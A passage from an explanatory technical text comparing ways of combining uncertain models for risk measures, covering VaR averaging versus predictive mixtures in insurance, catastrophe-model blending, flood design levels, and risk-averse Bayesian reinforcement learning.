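In a calculation from the paper's figures, the insurer gets almost the same VaR whether it averages the three models' VaRs or their probabilities, because the VaRs are close together and the models' tails fall off at similar rates. After 140 inverse gamma losses, the average posterior weights are 0.088 for the gamma, 0.298 for the lognormal and 0.614 for the inverse gamma. If the scales are well estimated, the three VaRs are about 167.1, 172.1 and 176.8. Their weighted average is 174.5, and the VaR of the mixture is within 0.1 of it.

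Bignozzi gives figures for both methods in the thesis. The candidates are the same three families, with different shapes, and the losses come from a gamma, lognormal, Weibull or inverse gamma distribution. The thesis divides the residual estimation risk by the amount by which the true VaR exceeds the mean:

| True distribution | Average VaR, 10 losses | VaR of mixture, 10 losses | Average VaR, 150 losses | VaR of mixture, 150 losses |
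|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Lognormal | 0.000 | −0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Weibull | 0.089 | 0.090 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Inverse gamma | −0.014 | −0.015 | −0.003 | −0.003 |

The largest difference between the methods is 0.002, or about 0.1 on a true VaR of 152.30. Bignozzi found no significant difference except that mixing took longer to compute.

But the design makes agreement likely. All four true distributions have a mean of 100 and a VaR at 0.99 of 152.30, and three of them supply the shapes of the candidates. If the models in a mixture share a 0.99 quantile, the mixture's quantile and the average of the models' quantiles both equal it. The result is good evidence that the choice doesn't matter when the candidates nearly agree about the quantile, but it has little bearing on a case like the warehouse, where the two models' VaRs were far apart.

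The choice of true distributions also explains why averaging sets too little capital for Weibull losses in the thesis but too much in the paper. The thesis gives the distributions the same VaR, while the paper gives them the same standard deviation. In the thesis, even the highest capital is too low for Weibull losses. With 150 Weibull losses, the average capital is 152.58 under the gamma family but only 145.61 under the inverse gamma, although the inverse gamma has the heavier tail. The estimate of the inverse gamma's scale depends on the reciprocals of the losses, so a few very small losses lower it. Adding a heavier-tailed family whose shape is fixed in advance therefore does not reliably make the capital safer.

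Bignozzi also tried a poorly chosen list of candidate models, ten gamma distributions with different shapes. For inverse gamma losses, using the most probable model left a normalised shortfall of 0.033 with 10 losses and 0.071 with 150. Averaging over the models gave a surplus of 0.029 with 10 losses and a shortfall of 0.046 with 150. The extra data concentrated the posterior on a wrong model, but averaging reduced the shortfall by keeping some weight on the others.

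In *Calculation of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall under model uncertainty*, Böttern (2015) simulated financial returns and averaged both risk measures over six models of those returns. Averaging improved the estimates, but weighting the models by how well they fitted was not clearly better than weighting them equally. Böttern preferred equal weights because they took less work.

### Two ways to blend catastrophe models

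Insurers often license more than one computer model of hurricanes or earthquakes and must combine the results. Bignozzi and Tsanakas note that averaging VaRs across models is the same as severity blending, in which an insurer averages the models' losses at each percentile. The alternative is to average the models' probabilities of exceeding each loss, which gives the predictive distribution.

Suppose an insurer gives two hurricane models equal weight. One puts the loss with a 1-in-200 annual chance at 100 million and the other at 300 million. Severity blending gives 200 million. To find the corresponding figure for the mixture, we also need to know how fast the tails fall. Suppose that the probability of exceeding a large loss $x$ is proportional to $x^{-a}$ under both models. If model $i$ has VaR $q_i$ at level $\alpha$ and weight $w_i$, the VaR of the mixture solves

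$$\sum_i w_i\,(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{q_i}{x}\right)^a = 1-\alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \Big(\sum_i w_i\,q_i^{\,a}\Big)^{1/a}.$$

The mixture gives 224 million with $a = 2$, 200 million with $a = 1$, the same as severity blending, and 187 million with $a = 0.5$. For tails of this kind, mixing gives a higher figure than severity blending whenever $a$ is above 1, which is also the condition for the mean loss to be finite.

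The methods differ more when one model leaves out a hazard. Suppose two earthquake models have equal weight, but only one includes a fault with a 0.8% annual chance of causing a loss of 500 million. Severity blending gives 250 million at both the 1-in-200 and 1-in-400 levels. The mixture has a 0.4% annual chance of losing 500 million, so its VaR is 0 at 1 in 200 and 500 million at 1 in 400. Neither model can produce a loss of 250 million, so that figure is a poor guide to what the insurer would have to pay after an earthquake.

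### Flood levels and expected probability

Engineers who design levees have disagreed about the same choice for decades. They often design for the flood that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year, and estimate its size from a short record of annual peaks. They can aim to estimate the true size of that flood, or to find the level that floods have a 1% chance of exceeding once uncertainty in the estimate is included. Hydrologists call the second aim "expected probability", and the level that meets it is the predictive quantile. Beard raised the choice between these aims in 1960, and Stedinger returned to it in 1983.

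Suppose a town has 30 years of annual peaks. Their logarithms are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the typical peak is 300 cubic metres per second. With the prior used earlier for normal losses, the estimates are:

| Estimate of the 1% flood | Cubic metres per second | Chance that next year's peak is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 960 | 1.5% |
| Posterior mean | about 1,010 | 1.2% |
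| Predictive | 1,050 | 1.0% |

The differences are larger for rarer floods. For the flood with a 0.1% annual chance, the plug-in estimate is about 1,410 and the predictive estimate is about 1,690. Floods would exceed the plug-in level about once in 400 years instead of once in 1,000.

Fawcett and Green (2018) compare posterior mean and predictive estimates of what extreme-value statisticians call return levels. In this example, the posterior mean is technically infinite, because the posterior for the standard deviation of the logarithms has a long upper tail and the flood level is exponential in that standard deviation. The 1,010 in the table assumes a moderate cap on the standard deviation. Averaging the logarithms of the flood levels instead would give about 990. The predictive quantile, by contrast, is the same flood whether one works in flows or logarithms.

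The case for expected probability is strongest when someone builds to the estimate. If 1,000 towns with separate 30-year records all used the plug-in level, about 15 would flood in an average year instead of the 10 expected at the nominal 1%. If each flood cost 100 million, a planner who assumed 10 floods would underestimate average yearly damage by about 500 million.

Critics can point out that the predictive level usually overestimates the 1% flood itself. Over repeated 30-year records from this river, it would typically be about 8% above the true level, while the plug-in estimate would be about 1% below. An agency mapping the land that the true 1% flood would cover could reasonably prefer the plug-in estimate.

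The predictive also does worse than the plug-in estimate at rating an existing levee. If the levee stands exactly at the true 1% level, the plug-in estimate of its annual chance of overtopping would average about 1.2% over repeated 30-year records, and the predictive estimate about 1.7%. The predictive's exact failure rate applies only to levees whose height depends on the data. For a levee of fixed height, the predictive probability is right on average over rivers distributed according to the prior, but the prior used here has infinite total weight, so it gives no such average. Records from similar rivers could supply a better prior.

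### Risk-averse agents that learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act from the rewards it receives. Its actions also reveal which model is true, so a risk criterion affects what the agent learns as well as the risks it takes. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, choose policies by the CVaR of the predictive distribution of the total return. They apply CVaR to returns, where higher is better, and define its level as the tail fraction, so their CVaR at 0.03 is the mean return over the worst 3% of episodes. This equals minus the CVaR at 0.97 of the corresponding loss.

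In their betting game, the agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet up to six times. Its chance of winning is the same each time but unknown, with a prior mean of 10/11. In their driving task, a car crosses a road network without knowing how long each of four types of road tends to take. It earns 80 for arriving, minus the travel time. They tested each policy on 2,000 episodes, drawing a new true model from the prior for each episode.

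| What the agent maximises | Betting, worst 3% | Betting, mean | Driving, worst 3% | Driving, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 0.00 | 59.36 | 5.56 | 50.16 |
| Mean of the worst 3%, under the predictive | 9.98 | 10.00 | 23.51 | 29.56 |
| Mean of the worst 3%, under a single averaged model | 0.00 | 15.72 | 20.65 | 30.13 |

In the driving task, using predictive CVaR instead of the mean more than quadruples the return in the worst episodes but lowers the average return by about 40%. In the betting game, the agent almost never bets. It has a 9% chance of losing the first bet, and a loss lowers its chance of winning the next from 91% to 45%, so it can't be expected to recover.

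The last row shows the result when the agent replaces the unknown model with its average. The agent then treats the bets as independent, each with a 10/11 chance of winning, so it puts the probability of losing all six at less than one in a million. The predictive probability is about 1.9%, because a low chance of winning would affect every bet. The averaged model gives the right probabilities for any single bet but leaves out the dependence between bets, as in the earlier medical pump example.

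The advantage is less clear for less extreme tails. When the agents maximise the mean of the worst 20% of betting episodes, the predictive method scores 20.09 and the averaged model 19.33, each with a standard error of about 1. In the driving task the gap is much larger, 27.76 against 20.42.

Rigter and colleagues did not test average or nested risk, but the betting game is simple enough to work out one case. Suppose the agent can either stake all 10 on a single bet or not bet. All CVaRs here are of losses, at level 0.97. The predictive chance of losing is 9%, so the worst 3% of outcomes are all losses and the risk of the predictive is 10. The prior puts about 72% probability on models in which the chance of losing is below 3%, and in many of these a loss is almost impossible. The average risk is therefore about −3.2, a gain. Nested CVaR is 10 again, because the worst 3% of models all have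 a CVaR of 10. An agent that used average risk would stake everything, while one that used either of the other criteria would not bet.

CVaR can be described as a worst case over capped reweightings of probabilities, and Rigter and colleagues extend this description to agents that learn. At the 3% level, the probability of any combination of model and outcomes can be raised by a factor of at most 33, whether by giving more weight to bad models, to bad luck within a model, or to both. Nested CVaR would allow a separate factor of up to 33 in each layer.

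Their test also favours their own criterion by design. It draws the true model from the prior and pools the returns from all episodes, so its score estimates the predictive CVaR. A policy designed for average or nested risk could beat the best predictive policy on that score only through sampling error. The experiment shows how well their algorithm approximates the best policy and how much worse simpler substitutes perform, but it can't show that predictive CVaR is the right objective.

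Other learning algorithms use nested risk. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calculates the expected return under each model and then averages these returns over the worst models, so it doesn't account for outcome risk within a model. *SENTINEL* uses a risk measure in both layers. It trains several learners on resampled data, treats their disagreement as model uncertainty, and adjusts their weights as it learns. The paper reports better risk-sensitive performance with nested risk than leading alternatives achieve, but those alternatives also learn differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of nesting.

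Ma and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, using a game in which a bettor repeatedly chooses how much to stake on an event of unknown probability. They test CVaR in both layers, an outer VaR or CVaR with an expectation inside, and expectations in both layers. The last two allow a comparison of nested risk with average risk on one task, although average risk is the same as the risk of the predictive when the inner measure is an expectation. They also test plug-in policies and a worst case over models sampled from the posterior. Every method learns from the same data, but the test fixes the true probability, so the score is the risk under one model instead of the predictive risk.

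They report that their nested approach is more robust and less variable than the risk-averse plug-in and the worst case, especially when the bettor has few past results. For example, suppose the bettor has seen one win, starts from a uniform prior and pays a 5% commission on winnings. The plug-in estimate of the chance of winning is 100%, so the bettor expects to gain 0.95 per unit staked and sees no risk. The posterior mean is 2/3, which gives an average expected gain of 0.30. With an outer CVaR at 0.9, the expected loss is 0.59 per unit, so the bettor stakes nothing.

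In their other experiment, a business decides how much stock to hold. As it observes more demand, the values and policies from the nested criterion converge to those for the true model. This convergence is a useful check on the algorithm, but it isn't a reason to prefer the nested criterion, because the other two criteria usually converge too.
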